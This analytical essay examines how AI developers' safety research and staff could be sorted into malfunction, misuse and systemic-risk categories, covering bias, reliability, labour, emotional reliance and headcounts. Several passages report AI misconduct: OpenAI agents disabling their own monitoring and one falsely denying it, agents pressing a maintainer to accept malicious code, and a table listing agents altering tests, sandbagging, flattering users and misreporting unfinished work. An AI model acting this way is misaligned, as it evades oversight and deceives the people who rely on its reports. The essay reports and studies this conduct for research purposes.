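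Incidents that share a mechanism can belong to different categories. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the OpenAI agents, Anthropic agents that pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and a hacking group that divided an attack among several agents to get around safeguards. The hacking group's attack is malicious use, but a developer's paper on how safety breaks down when agents work in groups could draw on all three cases.

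### The agents that weakened their own monitoring

The heading an incident belongs under can depend on an unknown cause, as in two incidents that OpenAI described in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. OpenAI discovered the other incident on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new version had removed its connection to the monitoring system so that the result would match a reference copy. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

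ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not rate these incidents among its most severe.

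If the agents misunderstood their instructions, the incidents are reliability failures, and better judgement about what an instruction covers would prevent them. If the agents have some tendency to avoid oversight, the incidents are evidence about loss of control. The false denial makes the second explanation harder to dismiss, although models also misreport their own work by mistake. A coder has no better information than OpenAI and shouldn't claim to know which explanation is right.

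OpenAI labels these cases "misalignment", which doesn't help sort them. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one of them, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

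OpenAI also uses "misalignment" for much more ordinary problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that uses reasoning models to examine how users respond in real conversations, detect when a model has done something wrong and work out why. Many of the failures the method finds would fall under reliability in the Report's categories. If coders took the word "misalignment" as a sign of research on loss of control, OpenAI's total for that category would rise because of its wording.

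### Bias: a harm that can come from a working system

The January 2025 edition classed bias as a malfunction because its scheme depended on the user's intentions. An employer with no wish to discriminate may use a model to rank job applicants, and the model may still rank equally qualified women lower. That harm is unintended, so it isn't malicious use. The edition devotes about eight pages to bias, roughly twice as many as to reliability.

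Systems classed as malfunctioning are often working as designed. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which applicants its managers would have hired, and the managers favoured men. A model that accurately reproduces their choices works as designed, and making it more accurate would make it reproduce their prejudice more closely. Work on reliability would then conflict with work on bias, even though a tally of work on malfunctions would count the two together.

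The same model could also cause harm in other categories, depending on whose intent counts and how widely it is used. If the managers knew about the pattern and wanted it, the harm would be malicious use. If many employers bought the model, an applicant it ranked unfairly could be rejected by all of them, making the harm partly systemic.

The 2026 edition has no heading for bias, so anyone sorting research by its headings would either leave out fairness research or count it as reliability research. Strauss and colleagues found that bias research was less prominent at companies than at universities.

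Developers' disclosures about fairness add little. In its 2026 index, Stanford HAI compared the published results of seven leading models on nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour. The test for fairness and bias was BBQ, which dates from 2021. Most entries were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two tests. However, almost all the developers reported results on common tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding.

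Stanford HAI cautions that these gaps don't mean developers ignore the subject, since they run internal tests but rarely disclose the results in a comparable form. Fairness is also hard to score because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a system that diagnoses patients, so a single figure for a general-purpose model is not very informative. Test results on factual accuracy are easier to publish and compare, so a count of publications would show more work on accuracy than on fairness even if a company spent the same effort on both.

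Studies in the index found that training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. For instance, improving privacy reduced fairness, and improving safety reduced accuracy. The techniques in two papers counted under malfunctions may therefore partly undo each other's benefits, which a count of papers doesn't show.

### Is reliability research safety research?

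Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that the January 2025 edition confused reliability with safety. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, an engineering discipline for finding hazards in a whole system, including its operators, organisations and rules. A single component, such as an AI model, can be reliable, but in system safety, safety is a property of the whole system, so nobody can establish it by examining the component alone.

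High reliability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can work perfectly for someone who wants to marginalise a group of people. Weather models in aviation make wrong predictions, yet flying remains safe because crews receive new measurements and are trained for sudden changes. Dobbe's argument implies that a developer could publish many papers on reliability without making anyone safer, and that a change in training or procedure might improve safety more without producing a paper.

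The aviation example applies less well to chatbots because pilots can check a forecast against instruments, while a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain often has nothing to check the answer against. Users also tend to trust answers that sound confident. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The model's reliability matters more when the surrounding system offers little protection. Dobbe would reply that developers should then build the protection or keep the model out of such settings. That is a fair point about policy, but research on harmful medical answers is still just as relevant to safety.

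Dobbe also objects to the term "unintended harm". Users may not foresee a malfunction, but once a failure is known its developer can, and the emphasis on users' intentions risks shifting responsibility onto people who cannot prevent it. This is a warning for anyone who reads the three categories as a record of blame. A developer that releases a model with a known flaw still produces a malfunction under the coding procedure, since foreseeing a harm is different from intending it. (Dobbe is among the informal reviewers listed in the 2026 edition, which kept reliability as a heading under malfunctions.)

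A more practical objection is that companies would do much of this research even if they had no interest in safety, because customers pay for chatbots that get facts right and agents that finish their work. Counting all of it as safety work would make a company look more careful whenever it improved its product. The objection is strongest for a paper that reports a higher score on a coding test and mentions no harm, and such a paper should not be counted.

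Unreliable systems do hurt people. Bengio and colleagues cite medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. Agents increase the risk because they act directly, which leaves people fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage. A study that measures how often an agent deletes the wrong files and tests a way to prevent it is safety research, even if it also helps the company sell its product. Commercial value is a poor reason to exclude a paper, but it does justify reporting reliability separately. Companies have every incentive to do this work, so a funder would learn little about what they neglect from a total dominated by it.

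Reliability work can also weaken a protection against loss of control. Bengio and colleagues thought such scenarios were out of reach partly because agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Fixing these faults makes agents more useful and reliable, but it also gives them an ability that a misaligned agent would need. Counting this work together with research on detecting sabotage treats both as serving the same goal.

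### Sixty papers in both years

An invented developer publishes 60 papers on malfunctions in one year and 60 the next.

| Kind of work | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Bias | 15 | 5 | −10 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 10 | −15 |
| All malfunctions | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Work on reliability has more than doubled, while work on bias has fallen by two-thirds and work on loss of control by 60%. A tally using only the three categories would show no change in malfunctions. If the developer's output on malicious use and systemic risks also stayed the same, the tally would be identical in both years, even if the developer had closed a team that studied misalignment and moved its staff to a product group.

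The rule for product research could also change the total. Suppose that 5 of the reliability papers in the first year and 30 in the second mention no harm and only report better performance. If the coder includes them, the malfunctions total is stable. If the coder excludes them, it falls by nearly half, from 55 papers in the first year to 30 in the second. Anyone publishing a total would therefore need to state the rule for reliability papers and give separate counts for reliability, bias and loss of control.

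### A test for splitting the category

The count of malfunction papers could be split under the Report's own headings, but the Report's boundary between reliability and loss of control depends on a future system's capabilities and on how severe the outcome would be. Someone sorting papers can't determine either from the paper itself. It would be more workable to sort papers by how the problem they study would change if models became more capable.

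Some evidence supports this distinction, as progress in general ability reduces some malfunctions and worsens others. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations and many other failures became less likely during 2025, while models became better at exploiting loopholes in tests and at recognising when they were being tested. Early evidence also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

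For a paper that the earlier procedure has placed under malfunctions, the coder would ask the following questions in order.

1. Is the harm that the system treats some groups of people worse than others? If so, code the paper as bias, even if the system works as its developer designed it.
2. Would a more capable model with the same tendencies cause less of the harm? If so, code the paper as reliability.
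3. Would such a model cause the harm more effectively, or hide it better? If so, code the paper as loss of control.
4. If the paper doesn't give enough information to answer, code it as undetermined.

The table applies the questions to the behaviours discussed above.

| Subject of the paper | Effect of greater capability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents court cases | It invents fewer | Reliability |
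| A model ranks equally qualified women lower | Not asked, because groups fare differently | Bias |
| A model flatters users to win their approval | It flatters more convincingly | Loss of control |
| An agent alters a test so that its faulty code passes | It finds more loopholes | Loss of control |
| A model scores badly on purpose in a safety test | It conceals its abilities better | Loss of control |
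| An agent reports unfinished work as finished | Depends on whether it lost track or hid a failure | Undetermined, unless the researchers establish the cause |
| An agent removes its monitoring while following instructions | Depends on whether it misunderstood or evaded oversight | Undetermined |

"Loss of control" is a dramatic name for a group that includes flattering chatbots, and the group would hold milder behaviour than the Report's section of that name. A tally could call the group "misaligned behaviour" instead, but it would need to publish the rule, because the Report's definition of misalignment is broad enough to include ordinary errors. Greater capability may also make a failure rarer but more dangerous. If a chatbot is wrong once in a thousand answers, its users may stop checking, and the total harm could rise. The coder should classify a paper on this kind of problem by the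 failure it studies and note the difficulty.

More codes will also produce more disagreement between coders, so the split needs its own practice round and agreement figure. Coders would probably disagree most about papers on false reports and disabled monitoring. In the invented example, suppose that 8 of the 45 reliability papers in the second year concern false reports whose cause the researchers did not establish. The count for reliability would then lie between 37 and 45, and the count for loss of control between 10 and 18. If the first year had no such papers, work on loss of control fell from 25 papers to between 10 and 18.

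## Which systemic-risk work do developers do, and which do they barely do?

Developers publish a lot on how AI changes work, and a growing amount on how chatbots affect the people who confide in them. Google and Mistral have measured the environmental impact of a chatbot's answer, and several companies do technical research on privacy. Developers' research on market concentration, the global divide in AI research, and institutions that all depend on one system is much less visible.

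Together, the two full editions of the Report list eight systemic risks, counting market concentration and single points of failure separately. The 2026 edition includes only two of these, the risks to the labour market and to human autonomy.

Work on a risk can measure the harm or reduce it. Estimating job losses measures harm, while training a chatbot not to encourage dependence reduces it. Delaney and colleagues counted tests for dangerous capabilities as safety research, although such tests don't remove any danger, so a tally that treats the categories alike should also count measurements of systemic harm. The distinction still matters because nearly all of the labour research only measures harm.

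### Labour: what Anthropic learns from Claude

Anthropic's main publication on labour is its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people give to Claude. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas earlier reports used seven-day samples. Classifiers labelled each conversation as work, personal use or coursework and recorded what it produced, such as a report or a piece of code. They also matched work conversations to the occupation that usually does the task, but the company does not know the user's actual job.

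Anthropic measured one aspect of automation by rating how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt.

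The June report also includes the first results of a survey that Anthropic linked to respondents' use of Claude. The linked sample covers about 9,700 people, with up to 20 sessions each. Nearly 60% expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year, and over a third expected it to do most or nearly all of their tasks. Early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about pay and job security.

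That optimism is weak evidence about the labour market. Around 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, so a translator who lost clients to AI and doesn't use Claude would not be in the sample.

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and that hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical knowledge. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A strength of the study is that it follows the same employees over time, but it covers one unusual company.

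A third strand of work forecasts AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030, treating every job as a bundle of tasks, of which AI automates some, helps with some and creates others. In scenarios where growth reaches up to about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than any in economic history, the model predicts a much richer society in which knowledge workers have worse wages and job prospects.

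### Labour: what OpenAI learns from ChatGPT

OpenAI's economists have tried to identify the jobs that AI will affect first. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted 921 US occupations by asking whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person must still be involved, and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to keep people employed. The results, as shares of jobs, were:

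| Group | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Higher risk of automation in the short term | 18% |
| Reorganised, with possible falls in employment | 24% |
| Growth because of AI | 12% |
| Less immediate change | 46% |

Richmond writes that these categories "are not job-loss forecasts". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 supplied two of the key ratings, namely how necessary a person is in each occupation and how demand would respond to a 10% fall in price. Richmond calls the demand estimates largely consistent with published research, but the one for teachers is a loose match, since GPT-5.4 put the response between −0.3 and −0.45 and the Wisconsin study Richmond cites found −0.72.

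Richmond then compared the groups with actual use and found that people used ChatGPT about three times as much for the tasks of high-risk jobs as for those of jobs under less immediate pressure. But OpenAI did not know the users' occupations, so heavy use for bookkeeping tasks could come from bookkeepers or from shop owners who no longer pay one, which would have opposite implications for bookkeepers' jobs.

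OpenAI's later study *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) suggests that this happens often. It analyses more than 800,000 messages from US users. OpenAI took each user's role from their ChatGPT Business account and used ChatGPT to sort the messages into generic tasks, tasks within the user's occupation and tasks from another one. Of the messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5% involved an occupation other than the user's. (The April check used consumer accounts, so the share there may differ.) The share was highest, at roughly three-quarters, among customer service workers, designers and human resources staff, according to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026). The study could not determine whether AI was creating this work or helping people with duties they already had. In September, OpenAI followed up with *How workers are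 unlocking new ways of working* (2026), on which of these tasks from other occupations become a regular part of people's work.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with the freelance platform Upwork on 10 November 2026, is the most recent study in the series. As Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) explains, the study found that fixed-price budgets were roughly 52% higher for AI-related postings than for comparable ones, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hired freelancers also recorded about 41% more hours on AI-related contracts, so the larger budgets may reflect larger projects more than better pay.

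SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which follows 49,610 freelancers on the same platform through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the freelancer's posted rate became more useful.

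The two studies are compatible, since AI-related projects can be larger than average while demand for writing or translation falls. But a reader who saw only the developer's summary would learn of larger budgets and more hours, and could miss that freelancers' experience had lost value.

### What usage data cannot show about jobs

Researchers find it difficult to connect data on what people ask chatbots to employment, wages or hiring, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a gap in the evidence. They cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment, and other research that found falling employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI.

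Outsiders can link AI use to labor-market outcomes when a developer releases its data. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, combined Anthropic's Economic Index with wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They compared changes in heavily exposed occupations with changes in the others, which removes trends common to both. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% among service workers.

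Edlich and Slok work for an investment firm, Apollo Global Management. Their measure has the same weakness as Richmond's because it also infers an occupation's exposure from the tasks people bring to Claude. The result for service workers deserves particular caution, since jobs such as food preparation account for little of Claude's use. Still, neither a usage log nor a survey of Claude's users could have revealed a fall in wages without a fall in employment.

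OpenAI made a similar release in October. Its *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) offers researchers data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

### Human autonomy: emotional reliance and disempowerment

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025. One combined automated analysis of conversations with a survey of users. The other was a four-week trial that randomly assigned almost 1,000 participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more.

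OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of acute crises such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues, who cite these figures, convert the 0.07% to about 490,000 people. On the same base, 0.15% is about a million people.

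Anthropic's largest study on the subject, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to a distorted view of reality, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. In Anthropic's example, Claude drafts a confrontational message, and the user sends it as written and later regrets it.

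Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations showed severe potential, depending on the subject. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk, while relationships and lifestyle carried much more. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, such rates would mean around 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

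Conversations in which disempowerment seemed to have actually happened were rarer than those with the potential for it. Anthropic's rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. A week of conversations also can't show whether the same person becomes more dependent over months. Bengio and colleagues name long-term evidence as one of the main gaps in this area.

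Users at first rated the disempowering conversations favourably, The Decoder reports, so a company that trains a model on people's ratings could make the problem worse without noticing. This gives developers a reason to look for it themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, and it later offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. The tests can reduce the harm directly, because OpenAI can retrain a model that fails, while the grants pay others to measure it.

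Besides emotional effects, the risks to autonomy include the loss of skills and the habit of accepting a machine's advice. Researchers outside the AI companies have produced much of the evidence on both. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, three months after clinics introduced AI, their clinicians had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Measuring this requires access to clinicians and patients, which a chatbot company doesn't have.

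### Environment, privacy and copyright

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, produced 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water. A month earlier, the French developer Mistral had estimated in a life-cycle analysis of its Large 2 model that a reply of about a page produced 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 45 millilitres of water. Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but the companies measured answers of different lengths and included different things in their calculations, so the ratio is not a reliable comparison of their chatbots' emissions.

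Energy use per prompt is a poor measure of the systemic risk, which depends on total consumption. One billion prompts a day at Google's median would use 240 megawatt-hours a day, or a steady 10 megawatts. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need at least 4 gigawatts, 400 times as much. A company could accurately report lower energy use per prompt every year while its total consumption rose. Engineers who make models cheaper to run reduce the energy used per answer, but they rarely present this as safety work.

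Developers both measure and reduce privacy risks. The central problem is memorisation, in which a model stores passages of its training data and can repeat them. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually began to output training data, including people's contact details. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Google released a small model trained this way, VaultGemma, in 2025. The noise makes the model somewhat less accurate, so companies have a commercial reason not to use the method in their best products.

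Memorisation research also bears on copyright, because the same experiment can recover a stranger's telephone number or a page of a novel. It therefore fits both 2025 headings, privacy and copyright. Preventing a model from reciting a novel does not settle whether its developer needed a licence to train on it. That question is for courts and legislatures, and outsiders struggle to get the evidence because companies usually disclose little about their training data. Bengio and colleagues accept protecting intellectual property and security as legitimate reasons for secrecy, but add that it can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. In their search, Strauss and colleagues found only two company papers on copyright.

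### Concentration, single points of failure and the research divide

Developers measure how people in different countries use AI, but the 2025 heading on the global divide concerned research and development. OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages sent per head. Microsoft has estimated adoption by country, largely from anonymised Windows data, and found that over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore used AI tools. These figures don't measure whether a country has a laboratory that could train a rival to ChatGPT.

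The cost of training explains much of that divide and of market concentration. Bengio and colleagues write that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. Developers know their own costs, customers and market shares better than anyone, but they have little reason to publish an analysis of their market power.

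Developers may have published relevant work that the existing counts were not designed to find. None of the eight topics that Strauss and colleagues used covers competition, and neither does any of their eight searches for harms after release. The work might be in submissions to competition authorities or engineers' reports on outages, which nobody would collect when looking for safety papers.

Developers may also reduce these risks without doing research on them. Releasing a model's weights lets researchers in poorer countries study and adapt a system they could not afford to train, and it gives a bank or hospital a fallback if its usual provider fails. A count of papers on the research divide would miss the release.

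### Developers' work on the eight risks

| Systemic risk | Edition | Developers' work | Does it measure or reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic's Economic Index, workforce study and scenarios; OpenAI's job framework and studies of messages and freelancers | Measures or forecasts |
| Human autonomy | 2026 | OpenAI and MIT's trial; Anthropic's study of disempowerment; OpenAI's reliance tests and grants | Mostly measures; the tests can reduce it |
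| Environment | 2025 | Google's figures per prompt; Mistral's life-cycle analysis | Measures |
| Privacy | 2025 | Extraction of memorised data; training with differential privacy | Both |
| Copyright | 2025 | Research on memorisation | Measures and partly reduces copying in outputs |
| Market concentration | 2025 | Unclear, since existing counts have no category for it | Unclear |
| Single points of failure | 2025 | Unclear; reports on outages may come closest | Unclear |
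| Global research divide | 2025 | Rankings of AI use by country | Measures use, not research capacity |

The number of entries in each row of the table is a poor guide to effort. The labour row has the most entries partly because two companies publish frequent instalments on the subject, and the privacy row condenses years of technical research into two examples.

### Does the remedy lie outside the model?

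Labour has the most visible research of the systemic risks, though a training team could do hardly anything to remedy the harm. Whether developers can fix a harm in the model therefore explains the kind of work they do better than the amount. They test models for emotional reliance, and privacy has technical remedies. Where the remedy is worker retraining, tax or wage policy, developers measure the effects and leave the rest to governments.

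Even for labour, developers can carry out some remedies themselves. Bengio and colleagues list pacing the deployment of AI so that workers have time to adapt, and prioritising systems that create new tasks for people. They caution that it is hard to predict whether a given system will replace workers or help them. Asking a company to slow a release is also different from asking it for another study, because a slower release would reduce its sales.

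### Could the findings hurt the company?

The most direct evidence is WIRED's late 2025 report that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The report, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, relies on four anonymous people who knew of the matter. At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was in effect working as the company's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo.

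OpenAI said that it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. That aim is reasonable, but it could also justify holding back a bad finding until there is a solution to announce with it. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

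The company's later output doesn't fit a simple story of suppression. In April 2026, OpenAI published Richmond's estimate that 18% of jobs face a higher short-term risk of automation, and Anthropic reported in October that it was hiring a smaller share of juniors. Neither company has to see these findings as damaging. An estimate that AI could do much of an accountant's work alarms accountants but appeals to the firms that employ them. The companies also have public positions to defend. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes their leaders as divided over whether AI will gut white-collar work or boost it. It helps to check whether the result of each company's study matches what its leaders already say.

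Commercial harm better explains the lack of papers on copyright and market concentration. A company that measured how many novels its model could recite would be producing evidence for writers who sue it, and one that documented its customers' dependence on it would be producing evidence for a competition authority. This agrees with Delaney and colleagues' reasoning about incentives, but it remains an inference, because the lack of papers doesn't establish the reason for it.

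### Are the researchers simply not called safety staff?

Research on AI's economic effects is part of developers' systemic-risk work. Anthropic's *Economics* page describes a team that studies AI's effects on individuals, firms and economies and also funds outside research. OpenAI's *Research and analysis* page attributes similar work to an Economic Research team, and neither team has "safety" in its name.

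OpenAI categorizes the team's studies on its website as inconsistently as its reports on influence campaigns. The table includes four studies mentioned above and an earlier study of consumers, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

| Study | Date | Where the website files it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer use of ChatGPT | September 2025 | Research, Publication and Global Affairs |
| Tasks from other occupations | July 2026 | Company |
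| Borrowed tasks that become routine | September 2026 | Global Affairs and Guides |
| Data on 165 work activities | October 2026 | Research |
| Freelance work on Upwork | November 2026 | Company |

None of the five appears under "Safety", and only two appear under "Research". A tally could therefore show zero for labour entirely because of how the company organises its website. A zero for concentration or the research divide may not have the same explanation, because it is unclear whether there is a body of work on either under another name.

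One could object that most of this research isn't safety work. A study showing that ChatGPT saves people time is closer to marketing, and OpenAI's page on consumer use presents its findings as evidence of economic value. The coding procedure offers a way to decide which studies count, since it starts with the harm the researchers want to reduce. Richmond's framework would count because it identifies where pressure on jobs may appear first. A study that mentions no harm would not count, even if economists later used its data to find one.

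### Should developers be expected to fill the gaps?

There is a serious case that developers shouldn't do systemic-risk work. Statistical agencies can follow wages and employment across a whole economy, universities can run long studies without a stake in the result, and competition authorities can demand documents from every firm in a market. A developer's own report on its market power would persuade few people even if it were accurate. Its safety researchers also have scarce skills, and only they can examine an unreleased model for signs that it will evade oversight. On this view, a low count for systemic risks may reflect a sensible division of labour. Bengio and colleagues give a less flattering reason, which is that companies have less incentive to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

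Only developers hold the data on how people use their chatbots. Bengio and colleagues report that limited access to real conversations prevents independent evaluation of how chatbots affect people. Nobody outside Anthropic could have carried out its study of 1.5 million conversations, and a university would need OpenAI's permission to repeat it with ChatGPT.

This reply works better for some risks than for others. For jobs, developers have only some of the data researchers need, and the rest is in payrolls and government surveys. Edlich and Slok's study suggests that publishing usage data may do more good than publishing another in-house analysis, although the company still chooses which activities to report and how to group them. Conversations about a user's marriage or mental health are too private to release this way, so developers' duty to do the research themselves is strongest for autonomy,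 and outsiders need some way to check the results. For energy and copyright, outsiders most need developers to disclose their total consumption and training data. A regulator could require either disclosure without asking the developer to write a paper.

Counting publications would be a poor way to compare these contributions. OpenAI's release of data on 165 activities would count as one item at most, the same as a blog post about people who ask for recipes, even though dozens of outside studies might depend on the data.

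## Can safety staff be counted by the three categories?

A staff count would include people whose work never becomes a paper. But developers publish little about who works on safety, and two outside estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. None of the estimates divides staff by the kind of risk they work on.

### The headcounts that exist

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, wrote that the people focused on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" and called the staffing figures "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary, gives the figures second-hand: about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. It attributes about 200 of them to OpenAI and two or three to xAI, which leaves about 170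 for the other two companies. Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose a counting method or define a safety role, so the total may combine alignment researchers with policy staff and people who enforce usage rules.

The method is clearer in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts the whole field in full-time equivalents. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess", according to the survey's comments section. The technical count includes teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and a separate list covers governance and advocacy.

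Readers disputed the low figures for companies. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against McAleese's 30. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to a longer list of organisations and a simpler growth model, but agreed that the company figures could be underestimates. The survey leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time, and there may be many of them.

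In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), which reported his account, noted that other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of existing models. Kokotajlo's numbers cover one group of specialists at one moment, and he was a critic of the company who no longer worked there.

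| Estimate | Date | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, as Mentat reports it | March 2026 | About 200 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 2 or 3 |
| McAleese, technical safety | 2025 | 15 | 30 | 40 | Not listed |
| McAleese, governance | 2025 | 10 | 10 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Kokotajlo, AGI safety | August 2024 | About 16 | None | None | None |

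McAleese's two lists give 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while Olson's estimate implies about 370. The gap is probably too large to be explained by hiring between 2025 and March 2026, and more likely reflects different definitions of safety staff. If Olson counted people who police misuse and McAleese did not, most of the extra staff would belong under malicious use. The choice of which jobs count as safety jobs would then determine much of the split between categories before anyone is sorted.

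The figures a developer has published since then cover a whole company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned sale of shares, describes a corporate structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the filing for a total of about 5,300 employees on 30 September. That total includes salespeople and accountants, so it gives the denominator for the share of staff who work on safety but not the numerator.

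The share of employees who work on safety depends on when the workforce was counted, because these companies grow so fast. Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) put Anthropic's workforce at about 1,500 in March, though that figure may already have been out of date. A hundred safety staff would be 6.7% of 1,500 employees and 1.9% of 5,300. The same post reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI kept 200 safety staff throughout, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

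### Teams are organised by function

Companies group staff by what they do, while the Report's categories describe harms. The usual job functions fit the three categories about as badly as the safety techniques in published papers do.

| Function | Typical work | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Training models to behave as intended | Mostly malfunctions, though the same training teaches models to refuse criminals |
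| Interpretability | Explaining how models reach their outputs | Cross-category |
| Safeguards | Building filters and banning accounts | Mostly malicious use, though filters also catch accidental harm |
| Evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies | Malicious use and malfunctions |
| Policy | Writing rules and advising governments | Any of the three, or none |

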